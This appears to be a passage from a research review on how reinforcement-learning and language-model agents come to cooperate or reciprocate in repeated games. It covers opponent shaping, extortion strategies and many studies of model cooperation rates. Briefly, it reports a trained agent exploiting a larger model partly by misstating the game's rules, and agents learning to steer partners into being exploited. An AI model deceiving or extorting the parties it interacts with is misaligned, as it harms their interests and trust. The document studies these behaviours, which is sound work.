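The selfish players in these simulations also considered only their payoff in the current game, so they never built a reputation, unlike the selfish players in the 1982 models. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues write that the behavior of a Bayesian Reciprocator "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it". That holds for the types they consider, but a selfish partner that plans ahead can do well by imitating that behavior half of the time.

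In the example above, suppose such a partner alternates between giving and keeping while the agent always gives. Each gift raises the agent's *b* from 0.5 to 0.655, and each refusal brings it back to 0.5. *b* never falls below 1/3, so the agent never stops giving. The partner averages 2.5 per exchange and the agent 0.5, whereas each would get 2 from honest cooperation. The agent would soon detect this pattern if its list included a type that gives half the time. Without that type, the agent treats every refusal as an accident, even though accidents should be only a tenth as common as these refusals.

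Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest giving agents more flexible priors so they can discover new types. People may already do something like this. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants predicted how others would divide payoffs. A model that treated motives as points in a continuous space fitted these predictions better than over 15,000 models with discrete types. A continuous space would cover partners slightly less generous than a listed type, but it would not by itself cover partners that change their behavior to build a reputation.

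*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes agents that learn a cooperative policy and an adversarial one at the same time, and choose between them by explicitly predicting how the other agent will respond.

### Early work on training agents to reciprocate

Reinforcement learning changes an agent's behavior to increase its reward. Selfish agents trained this way against each other usually end up defecting. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, tried to prevent this by making agents unsure whether their partners shared their interests. In each training game, agents received random shares of each other's rewards. Each agent saw only a noisy estimate of these shares, and the amount of noise varied between agents. An agent that couldn't tell how much its partner benefited from its reward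 had a reason to watch what the partner did.

Baker then tested the agents in an ordinary repeated dilemma without shared rewards or noise. They cooperated with each other and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained without shared rewards defected. Reciprocity was more stable when training included uncertainty. Further tests showed that reciprocity depended on agents having different information and sometimes playing past versions of themselves. In games with three agents, some also learned to judge a partner by how it had treated others, though far from perfectly.

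Baker cites the 1982 paper as a precedent, but the doubt operates at a different time. The players in the 1982 paper cooperate because of doubt they have while playing. Baker's agents formed their habits under doubt during training, and they kept reciprocating in a test where they had exact information that nobody shared rewards.

Opponent shaping trains an agent to account for how its partner learns. An ordinary learner treats its partner's strategy as fixed. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the settings of the two agents' strategies, it adjusts θ₁ to raise its expected payoff *V*(θ₁, θ₂). *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method, LOLA, that instead adjusts θ₁ to raise *V*(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change the partner is about to make as it learns. An agent trained this way can discover that punishing defection teaches its partner to cooperate. LOLA was one of the first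 general learning methods to find tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

*COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Each tries to shape the other's learning without accounting for the other doing the same.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) explains why agents that shape each other's learning sometimes cooperate. Against an ordinary learner, a shaping agent learned extortion, which means rewarding the partner just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the gains. When two agents that had learned extortion were then trained against each other, they became cooperative. Agents also learned to cooperate in a mixed group of shaping agents and ordinary learners, but agents in a group of only shaping agents kept defecting against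 each other.

### Inference learned during training

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents can develop the same dynamics without any special method for shaping. Its agents were small sequence models, neural networks that choose each move based on the whole game so far. Such a network can adapt to a partner during a game without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this in-context learning.

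The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with simultaneous moves, and each payoff was 1 lower than the one used here. In half of their games, the partner was another learning agent. In the rest, it was a fixed strategy with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

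Weis and colleagues trained agents in two ways. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the other, each agent learned to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves, and used these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead before choosing a move. Agents learned to cooperate with each other under both methods.

The researchers then reproduced the process one step at a time:

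1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out which kind of strategy it faced and to move to a best response within the game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, whose readiness to adapt made it exploitable.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced the change until both cooperated.

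Extortion works on a partner that adapts by looking for its best response, because that response is to give in. William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies of this kind in 2012. With the payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, suppose the extorter cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.5 after exploiting its partner, 0.3 after being exploited, and 0 after mutual defection. In a long game, whatever the partner does, the extorter's average payoff then exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by three times as much as the partner's does. A partner that always defects gets 1, while one that always cooperates gets about 1.43, the most it can get, and the extorter then gets about 2.29.

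Two players who both follow this strategy soon reach mutual defection and stay there, because neither ever cooperates after a round of mutual defection. Each would earn more if both cooperated. If both can learn, each therefore has an incentive to extort less, which fits what Weis and colleagues observed in step 3.

That step was less reliable under standard reinforcement learning. The extorting agents became more cooperative at first, but in some runs they later returned to mutual defection.

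### Why agents that knew their partners defected

To find out what cooperation depended on, Weis and colleagues removed the partners with random fixed strategies from training, so that agents met only other learning agents. The agents ended in mutual defection. They had no varied partners to adapt to, so they had no reason to learn to adapt.

The other test used the same mixture of partners but identified each one to the agent at the start of the game. The agent received either all five probabilities of its partner's fixed strategy or a marker showing that its partner was another learning agent. These agents also ended in mutual defection.

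An agent that knows a partner's full strategy can choose its reply without watching the partner play, so it doesn't need to learn to adapt during a game. The marker for learning agents also lets it treat them separately, so what it learns from the fixed strategies need not affect how it plays against learners. The half of its training against learners then comes to resemble the test with no fixed strategies. Agents that don't adapt can't be extorted, so they lose the pressure that moved them away from defection.

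Common knowledge of types also ends cooperation in the 1982 models, but uncertainty works differently there, because a selfish player gains from being mistaken for a tit-for-tat player. In Weis and colleagues' games, being mistaken for a fixed strategy usually hurts an agent, because the other agent defects heavily against fixed strategies that don't resemble tit-for-tat. An agent does better when its partner finds that it responds to pressure.

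Few of the random strategies resembled tit-for-tat. A strategy cooperates at least 90 percent of the time after its partner cooperates, and at most 10 percent of the time after its partner defects, only if each of its four probabilities for later rounds falls in a specific tenth of its range. That happens once in 10,000 draws, or once in 20,000 games when half the partners are learners. At that probability, the 1982 bound would guarantee imitation of tit-for-tat only while more than about 160,000 rounds remained. The bound is loose, and weaker forms of reciprocity were more common in the pool, but the 1982 argument gives little reason to expect cooperation in 100 rounds.

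The 1982 players are also fully rational from the start, and their doubt affects their best strategy in the current game. For Weis and colleagues' agents, uncertainty determines which abilities they develop over many thousands of games. The researchers identified partners throughout training, rather than revealing identities to agents that had already learned to cooperate. The experiment therefore supports hiding identities during training, but it doesn't show whether AI agents would stop cooperating if they learned more about each other after deployment.

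The experiment also does not show that cooperation would survive between perfectly rational agents. The game had a fixed length, so backward induction would rule out cooperation if the agents' selfishness were common knowledge. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds because networks this small then behave roughly as if the game had no end. They also prove that their prediction-based method has equilibria in which no agent can improve its predictions of the games it plays, but the proof does not establish that agents cooperate in such an equilibrium.

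### What trained agents believe about their partners

Weis and colleagues' prediction-based agents have no built-in list of types and no dedicated place to store beliefs about beliefs. But an agent that simulates the next 15 rounds has to predict how its partner will react to its moves, and if the partner is also learning, those reactions depend on what the partner has inferred so far. The agent's network may therefore carry some information about its partner's beliefs, though Weis and colleagues measured only behavior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that idealized agents that also predict themselves can model each other consistently at every level, provided their priors contain a grain of truth. Weis and colleagues' agents approximate these idealized agents in practice.

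The mixture of training partners acts as the trained agent's prior. The fixed strategies covered every possible way of responding to the previous round alone, but none took earlier rounds into account. They therefore did not include a partner that cooperates for 50 rounds and then defects, or most human partners. A Bayesian Reciprocator follows a known rule even when its partner is not one of its listed types, so a developer can calculate its mistakes in advance, as in the example of the alternating partner. A network's response to an unfamiliar partner is much harder to predict.

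*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tested two other in-context learning methods in a cooking game played with a teammate. With teammates they had not met in training, agents often did worse than agents acting at random, and they didn't clearly improve over long periods of play. The result doesn't transfer directly to the prisoner's dilemma, because the cooking game was fully cooperative and much more complex, and each agent could see only part of it. But it does show that training with many partners doesn't always teach an agent to adapt to new ones.

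Agents that learn through extortion may also treat partners unequally. Meulemans and colleagues' shaping agents cooperated with each other but continued to exploit ordinary learners. In a game where two players harvest apples and must clean a river to keep the apples growing, the shaping agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning. Those learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. A person or a simpler program that adapts readily could end up in the same position.

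### Variety among learners and larger models

Later work supports the idea that variety among agents helps them cooperate. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies populations whose members learn at different speeds. Populations with more varied speeds could sustain cooperation at lower benefit-to-cost ratios. At some intermediate ratios, populations cooperated only if the speeds varied enough. Slow learners helped by continuing to return cooperation while faster learners drifted away from it. This variety differs from that of Weis and colleagues' random strategies, so the result is related evidence, not a replication.

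Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test with language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train several open-weight models in three games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its name and move labels disguised. In the dilemma, all the models cooperated to some extent before training, and training drove them towards defection.

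Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that needs little enough compute to use on large models. Ordinary training reinforces a move according to its advantage, which is how much better it turned out for the agent than expected. Advantage Alignment adds a term that multiplies the partner's advantage from the move by the sum of the agent's own recent advantages. This term reinforces moves that help the partner when the agent has been doing better than expected, and moves that hurt the partner when it has been doing worse. This builds reciprocity into the training rule, whereas in Weis and colleagues' experiment it had to emerge.

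With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against defectors. A new agent trained to earn as much as possible against the finished model learned to cooperate with it. An agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, learned to exploit that model, partly by misstating the rules of the game.

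Training an agent against its own earlier versions was not enough by itself to produce cooperation. When Piche and colleagues removed the added term but kept a store of earlier versions as opponents, every run ended in greedy play, and the average reward in the dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1.0. This is consistent with the results of Weis and colleagues, because earlier versions of one model vary much less than random strategies do. Neither group tested whether language models would learn to cooperate from a pool as varied as the one Weis and colleagues used.

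Advantage Alignment was also fragile. Two of eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train an Olmo model with the same settings ended with the model producing malformed text. The method needs the partner's rewards during training, which developers could supply for copies of their own agent but would often lack for a competitor's. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a method for language models that relies on interaction alone. Its agents learned to steer their partners into cooperating in some games and into being exploited in others.

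## Do language model agents meet the conditions for reciprocal cooperation?

In theory, reciprocal cooperation requires an agent to have a type stable enough for partners to infer, to predict what a partner will do from the partner's past actions, and to act on the beliefs it forms. An agent that repays kindness must also judge what its partner expected. Researchers tested language models on all four conditions in 2026, though mostly in separate studies with different models and games.

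### Do models have stable types?

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, over 51,906 trials. In the ten games that tested cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models behaved much more alike in coordination games and in competitive games such as auctions. Knowing which model a partner runs on therefore helps predict whether it will cooperate.

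However, the agent would need to know the exact model version. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 percent for 2.5 and 56.8 percent for 3. Neither trend held across all of the developer's models. Cooperation rose from 23.0 percent for GPT-5.3 to 48.4 percent for GPT-5.4, and fell from 56.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's four larger models varied less, with rates between 69.0 and 71.5 percent.

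These overall rates partly reflect the partners each model met. Nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each game and strategy. The other 16, mostly cheaper models, also played each other and themselves. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72 percent of the preceding rounds, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5's partners in 50 percent. If Haiku had met partners as cooperative as Opus's and responded to them as it did in the study, it would have cooperated about 14 percentage points more often, closing nearly half the gap between the two models' cooperation rates.

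Instructions can change a model's behavior even more than a change of version does. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers asked each model for its move in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and after each possible outcome of the previous round, 50 times per situation. The prompt called the moves L and R and did not name the game. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Adding the sentence "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five defect almost all the time. Adding "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate unconditionally.

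A more ordinary instruction, "Maximize your own number of points", made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always. An operator could easily write something similar without meaning to change how the agent treats its partners, and those partners would not see the instruction.

Models also change how often they cooperate when every payoff is multiplied by the same factor, which leaves a selfish agent's best strategy unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with factors between 0.01 and 1,000. The models played 10,000 ten-round dilemmas in all, each against copies of itself. Grok 4.20 cooperated between 27 and 91 percent of the time, depending on the factor. Cooperation rates varied by 24 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Nano, 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 8 to 10 for Qwen3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

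Grok cooperated more at higher stakes and Qwen slightly less. The largest changes came at factors below 1, where the payoffs included decimals. An agent that values reciprocity might respond to the stakes. Higher stakes strengthen reciprocity in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model and weaken it in Rabin's, but neither model fits all of these results.

Within each model, the effect of payoff scale was about twice as large in some prompt languages as in others, although the Arabic and Chinese prompts also worded the goal differently. Directly describing the agent's character did not reliably produce matching behavior. Qwen cooperated 68 to 91 percentage points less when the prompt called it "cooperative" than when the prompt called it "selfish". The prompt described a criminal interrogation, so Qwen may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police, but Han and colleagues did not establish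 the cause.

A model's name is therefore a weak guide to its type, which depends on the model's version, instructions and setting. These may stay fixed for a long time within one deployment, so a partner could learn the type from repeated play, but what it learns may not apply to the same model in another deployment.

### Reciprocating or merely cooperating

To judge whether cooperating is worthwhile, an agent needs to know how much its own move changes what its partner does next, not just how often the partner cooperates overall. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *c* after the agent cooperates and *d* after it defects. With the payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, an agent that always cooperates in a long game averages 2*c* per round, and one that always defects averages 3*d* + (1 − *d*) = 1 + 2*d*. Cooperating is therefore better if *c* − *d* is above one half.

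Affonso reports both probabilities for every model, pooled over the cooperation games and all partners. The table gives seven of the 25.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperates (*c*) | After partner defects (*d*) | *c* − *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 63.4 |
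| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 60.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Ministral 14B have similar overall cooperation rates, but a partner would do better to cooperate with Haiku and exploit Ministral. The difference is above 50 points for 13 of the 25 models: the six Claude models, the three Gemini 3 models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

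These differences may overstate reciprocity. Many of the fixed strategies copy their partner's moves, so a model that only repeated its own last move would often cooperate after its partner had cooperated. This is a real concern because Han and colleagues found that their models' choices generally depended more on the model's own previous move than on the partner's.

Two other results avoid this problem. In Affonso's study, the larger Claude models always cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, and cooperated far less with one that always defected. Neither partner reacts to what the model does, so the models must have been responding to the partner. Pal and colleagues chose the previous round's outcome themselves, so we can compare cases in which the model's own last move was the same. When the model and its partner had both cooperated, all five models cooperated 50 times out of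 50. When the model had cooperated but its partner had defected, four of them never cooperated, and Llama cooperated 13 times out of 50.

After the model itself had defected, the results were less consistent. Whatever the partner had done, GPT-4o kept defecting and Claude Sonnet 4 returned to cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the reverse of reciprocating, cooperating in 1 of 50 trials if the partner had cooperated and 21 of 50 if it had defected. Llama reciprocated most consistently, with 49 and 28 in the same two conditions. Yet in Affonso's study, the same Llama model cooperated less after its partner cooperated, so even the direction of a model's response can evidently depend on the test. Affonso pooled ten games and showed models the full history, while Pal and colleagues showed them one round of one game.

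### The last round

The final round of a game of known length separates reciprocal types from selfish agents that reciprocate only while it benefits them. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1 percent of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Between the same two rounds, cooperation fell from 47.1 to 1.5 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 60.9 to 32.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated 55.6 percent of the time in round nine and 56.9 percent in round ten.

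Affonso compares Gemini's pattern to the reputation building in the 1982 model, but a simpler explanation also fits. The frontier models faced only fixed strategies, and the best reply to tit-for-tat in a ten-round game is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. A language model could do this without considering what its partner believed about it.

Claude cooperated in the last round, as a reciprocal type would, and Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake. Or they may have failed to notice that defecting would earn them more points. Noticing this doesn't take a long chain of backward induction, because defecting in the last round earns more whatever the partner does. When Pal and colleagues had five models play ten-round games with each other, only GPT-5 defected in a last round it knew about, and the others cooperated throughout. But Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini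 and GPT-4o readily defected when told to maximize their points, so they could recognize the benefit of defecting when the prompt made points the goal, which makes it less likely that they had simply overlooked it.

### Strategies from textbooks

The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat appear in many books and papers, so a model could reciprocate because it recognizes the game. Pal and colleagues used neutral labels, which make the game harder to recognize, but their first experiment used the standard payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, from which a model could still identify it.

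A better test is whether a model changes its play when the incentives change. Claude Sonnet 4 played the same strategy, called Forgiver, whether the game had a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of ending after each round. Forgiver defects only in the round after its partner exploits it, so a partner that always defects gets payoffs of 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. If each round has a 50 percent chance of being the last, the partner's expected total is 7.33, compared with 6 for always cooperating, so Forgiver rewards exploitation. Gemini and GPT-5, by contrast, cooperated less as the expected length of the game fell. When Pal and colleagues raised the temptation to defect, most of the models also changed their play in roughly the expected direction, with some odd reversals.

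The researchers also asked the models for moves based on the last two rounds, which the literature covers much less. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced strategies that cooperate fully with a copy of themselves and that no partner could profitably exploit in a very long game, but Gemini and Llama did not. This suggests that some models can do more than repeat well-known strategies, though two-round strategies have also been published.

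Models also do not follow the textbook strategies closely. Han and colleagues matched each agent's play to the nearest of four standard strategies, but 94.6 percent of the games labelled tit-for-tat did not exactly fit any of the four. A partner that inferred "tit-for-tat" from a few rounds with such a model would often mispredict its later moves.

### Predicting a partner from its history

To decide whether to cooperate, an agent has to predict how its partner will respond to each of its possible moves, and the partner's past rate of cooperation is not enough to predict this. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces reasoning by Qwen3-8B that treats the partner's behavior as fixed, although the partner's next move depended on what the model did. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the model calculated that if its partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and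 defecting 4*p* + 1. In one case, it estimated *p* at about 0.5 from the history, but the estimate could not affect the choice because defecting is worth more for any *p*.

Jung and colleagues tested five small open-weight models in 30-round games against fixed strategies. Two of these strategies were generous and two were extortionate. A good reciprocator should cooperate much more with the generous ones. Qwen3-8B cooperated with them 53 percentage points more often, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model 33 points more often, and Olmo 3 7B Think only 2 points more often. These three models reason at length before they answer. The two that don't, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, cooperated about equally with both kinds of partner. Llama could have looked like a reliable partner from its cooperation rate alone, but it cooperated 28 points more often after its partner had exploited it than after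 mutual cooperation.

Qwen's difference rose from 53 to 80 points after a one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. The reminder contained no information about the partner, so Qwen could evidently already tell the partners apart well enough, but had been using what it learned to choose the best move for a single round instead of to get the highest total.

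The same study gave models a stranger's public score and a short record of its past moves, then had them play a single round. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the other two models 37 points more. A selfish agent playing a single unobserved round would defect against both, so the difference is evidence of conditional cooperation, or at least of a habit that resembles it. However, when their choices were private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with the top score than against those just below it.

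Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, tried to predict whether an agent would accept an offer, using up to 16 of its earlier games. Student teams had built the 91 bargaining and negotiating agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models, with different prompts and control code. The researchers measured how often a prediction method gave a higher score to an offer the agent accepted than to one it rejected. Guessing would do this 50 percent of the time.

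When Shapira and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 16 of an agent's earlier games and asked it to predict the agent's decisions, it scored about 77 percent in bargaining and 79 percent in negotiation. A specialized statistical model scored 83 and 85 percent. The researchers had trained it on the decisions of 13 other agents and gave it the internal activity of a small language model that had read the same dialogue. Without any of the agent's earlier games, this model scored only 67 percent in bargaining, so the agent's own history clearly improved its predictions.

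The gap was much wider for predicting the size of the next bargaining offer. Gemini's predictions were worse than always guessing the average, while the trained model explained about two thirds of the variation.

These results support the idea that an agent can learn an unfamiliar partner's type from a modest number of encounters. They also suggest that asking a general-purpose model is not the best way to learn it. However, Shapira and colleagues studied agents that negotiated prices and shares, and did not test whether a predictor could forecast how an agent would respond to cooperation or defection.

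### Beliefs about what the partner expects

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for second-order beliefs in the choices of 2,099 language model agents and 251 people. In each of the first game's 150 rounds, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee wants to shirk only when there is no inspection. A program played the employer and predicted how the employee would react to its moves, so the employee could gain by considering those predictions.

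GPT-5 earned about as much as people. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less at first. They improved when Sohail and colleagues asked them to predict the employer's move and used that prediction to select the best reply, and GPT-4.1 then matched people too. The researchers also compared several mathematical models of how players learn, and the one that included second-order beliefs best fitted people, GPT-5, and the prompted versions of GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

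A good fit does not mean that the beliefs were accurate, and only GPT-4.1's predictions were right more often than chance. DeepSeek's were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both models earned more with the new prompt. Across the groups, players who changed their move more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making play less rigid. Before the change, DeepSeek had chosen to work in just 1.4 percent of rounds.

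The second game was rock-paper-scissors with neutral labels, against programs that reasoned zero, one or two levels deep. GPT-5 did better than people against every opponent, and its advantage was largest against the deepest reasoner. People did slightly worse as their opponents became more sophisticated, and DeepSeek did much worse. The textbook strategy is to choose at random, which only breaks even on average, so GPT-5 could not have got this result by recalling it and had to work out how each opponent was reasoning about it.

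The evidence on beliefs is again indirect. Sohail and colleagues inferred beliefs from choices and found no dominant belief in nearly half of the rounds. Agents that more often adapted correctly to their opponent's depth did not score significantly higher.

Reciprocity requires a similar kind of belief, but one that is harder to form. GPT-5 played 40 rounds against each opponent, whereas a second mover in the sequential dilemma may have to estimate from a single move how confident the first mover was that its cooperation would be returned. Competition also corrects mistakes, because a player that misjudges its opponent loses points. But a second mover that underestimates its partner's kindness, by wrongly concluding that the partner took no risk, may defect and get 3 instead of 2, so its payoff does not reveal the error.

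### Acting on beliefs

An agent with accurate beliefs can still choose badly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared what models reported about hidden facts in a game, what their internal activity revealed, and what they did. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-player games, a version of poker and a hidden-identity game. To read the internal activity, they trained linear probes, simple statistical models that predict a hidden fact, such as an opponent's strategy, from a network's activations.

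The probes were more accurate than the models' own reports in four of five tasks. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues' predictor found a small model's internal activity more useful than that model's answer. An agent that asks a partner, or even itself, for a stated belief may therefore miss information the network has computed. But the internal estimates gave too much weight to the first and latest rounds, and they moved further from Bayes' rule as a game went on, which would be a handicap in long games, where reputations matter most.

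Models also made poor use of these estimates. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that choosing the best action given the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95 percent of games. Writing the beliefs into the prompt made the models' actions follow them more closely but did not consistently raise payoffs.

The 95 percent figure may overstate what the model can use, because a probe learns from the correct answers and can extract information that is inaccessible to the model. In the repeated games, the prompt also told models to reply with a single letter and no explanation, which left little room to reason from belief to action. The opponents in these games ignored past moves, so the games tested best responses to a fixed opponent rather than reciprocity.

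*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compares the stated beliefs and actions of Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models at each decision in games with hidden information. Its benchmark is the belief that Bayes' rule would give if everyone played an equilibrium. The models' stated beliefs were only 16 to 29 percent closer to this benchmark than a guess that every possibility was equally likely. Against opponents that do not play the equilibrium, a belief can differ from the benchmark and still be right, so distance from the benchmark is an imperfect measure of accuracy.

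Comparing actions with stated beliefs avoids that problem, because it tests only whether an action was a best response to the belief the model had stated. Where actions responded to the situation at all, Qwen's agreed with its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral's 17 points more often, and OLMo's slightly less often than chance. The models stated their beliefs and chose their actions in response to separate prompts, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in the prompts' wording.

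Kang's learning agents avoid this weakness by sampling a hypothesis about the partner and playing a best response to it. Sohail and colleagues' second prompt similarly turned a prediction into a move. Both approaches suggest that developers can partly correct the weakness by making the step from belief to action explicit, though the action will still be wrong if the belief is.

### How far models meet the conditions

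The most advanced models in these studies include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have since released stronger ones. Most of the evidence that models predict poorly or fail to act on their beliefs comes from smaller or older models, so newer ones may do better. Cooperation rates are harder to extrapolate because they have risen between some versions and fallen between others.

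| Condition | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A stable type | Affonso: cooperation from 1.5% to 71.5%, with large shifts between versions. Pal and colleagues: one sentence can reverse play. | Met at most within one version, prompt and setting |
| Reciprocity, not just cooperation | Affonso: a difference above 50 points in 13 of 25 models. Jung and colleagues: some small models do not distinguish generous partners from extortionate ones. | Met by many larger models in simple games; in a known last round, some kept cooperating and others stopped |
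| Prediction from history | Shapira and colleagues: 16 past games help a lot, but a trained predictor beats direct prompting. | Partly met; better with a specialized tool |
| Accurate second-order beliefs | Sohail and colleagues: GPT-5 matched people in one competitive game and beat them in another. | Promising for GPT-5; untested for judging kindness |
| Acting on beliefs | Sobotka and colleagues: better use of decoded beliefs would raise payoffs in about 95% of games. *Instrumenting Failure*: weak agreement between stated beliefs and actions. | Not reliably met by the open-weight models tested |

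## Can an agent use its own reasoning to predict a similar partner?

Most of the agents described so far predict a partner from its past moves or its likely type. An agent that meets a close copy of itself can also use its own reasoning. If the two think alike and face the same decision, they will probably choose the same way, so each can treat its own decision as evidence of the other's. This is called similarity inference. It can lead two selfish strangers to cooperate in a single simultaneous dilemma, where neither can see the other's choice beforehand or reciprocate afterward.

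Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability *s*. If the agent cooperates, it gets 2 when the partner matches it and 0 otherwise, so it expects 2*s*. If it defects, it gets 1 when the partner matches it and 3 otherwise, so it expects *s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − 2*s*. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *s* is above 0.75. When *s* is 0.8, the expected payoff is 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.

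The threshold depends on what a dissimilar partner would do. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, assume that the partner follows the agent's choice with probability *b* and otherwise does what it would have done anyway. If it would have defected, cooperating yields 2*b* and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better when *b* is above one half. The two results agree because, with these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever it raises the partner's probability of cooperating by more than one half. In the model of Kundu and colleagues, that increase is *b*. If the partner instead matches the agent's choice with probability *s*, cooperating raises the probability from 1 − *s* to *s*. This increase of 2*s* − 1 exceeds one half when *s* is above 0.75.

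### Inferring a partner's type from one's own

Some inferences from similarity are uncontroversial. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the partner came from the same training as the agent and has the same type. If it did not, there is a 30 percent chance that it is reciprocal. An agent that knows it is reciprocal should put the probability that its partner is reciprocal at 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. A selfish agent should put it at 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. In the sequential dilemma, where the threshold is one half, the reciprocal agent therefore has good reason to move first and cooperate, while the selfish one does not. Both types were fixed before play began, so the agent is only using its own type as evidence about its partner's.

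Treating an agent's own choice as evidence of its partner's is more contentious, and it is less useful in the sequential game. A selfish second mover has already seen the first mover's choice, so it learns nothing more about that choice from its own reply, and it defects to get a payoff of 3. A selfish first mover that imagines itself in its copy's place predicts this and defects too. Similarity inference therefore works when neither agent has seen the other's choice, but reciprocity requires the second mover to have seen the first mover's.

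An agent could instead ask which policy would be best if every copy followed it in both roles. The best policy would be to return cooperation, since two copies would then get 2 each instead of 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) mentions decision theories that evaluate whole policies like this, but does not pursue them because they are hard to formalize for long sequences of decisions.

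### Does a choice count as evidence if it causes nothing?

An evidential reasoner picks the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Against an exact copy, it cooperates, because it can infer the copy's choice from its own, and mutual cooperation is worth 2 to it, compared with 1 for mutual defection. The best argument for this way of reasoning is that the two agents can't choose differently, so an agent knows it can't get 3 by defecting while its copy cooperates.

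A causal reasoner replies that the copy's choice does not depend on the agent's. The copy may already have chosen, and whatever it chose, the agent gets 1 more by defecting. A friend who could see the copy's choice and cared only about the agent's payoff would advise defecting in either case, and it seems odd for the agent to reject advice it knows it would receive.

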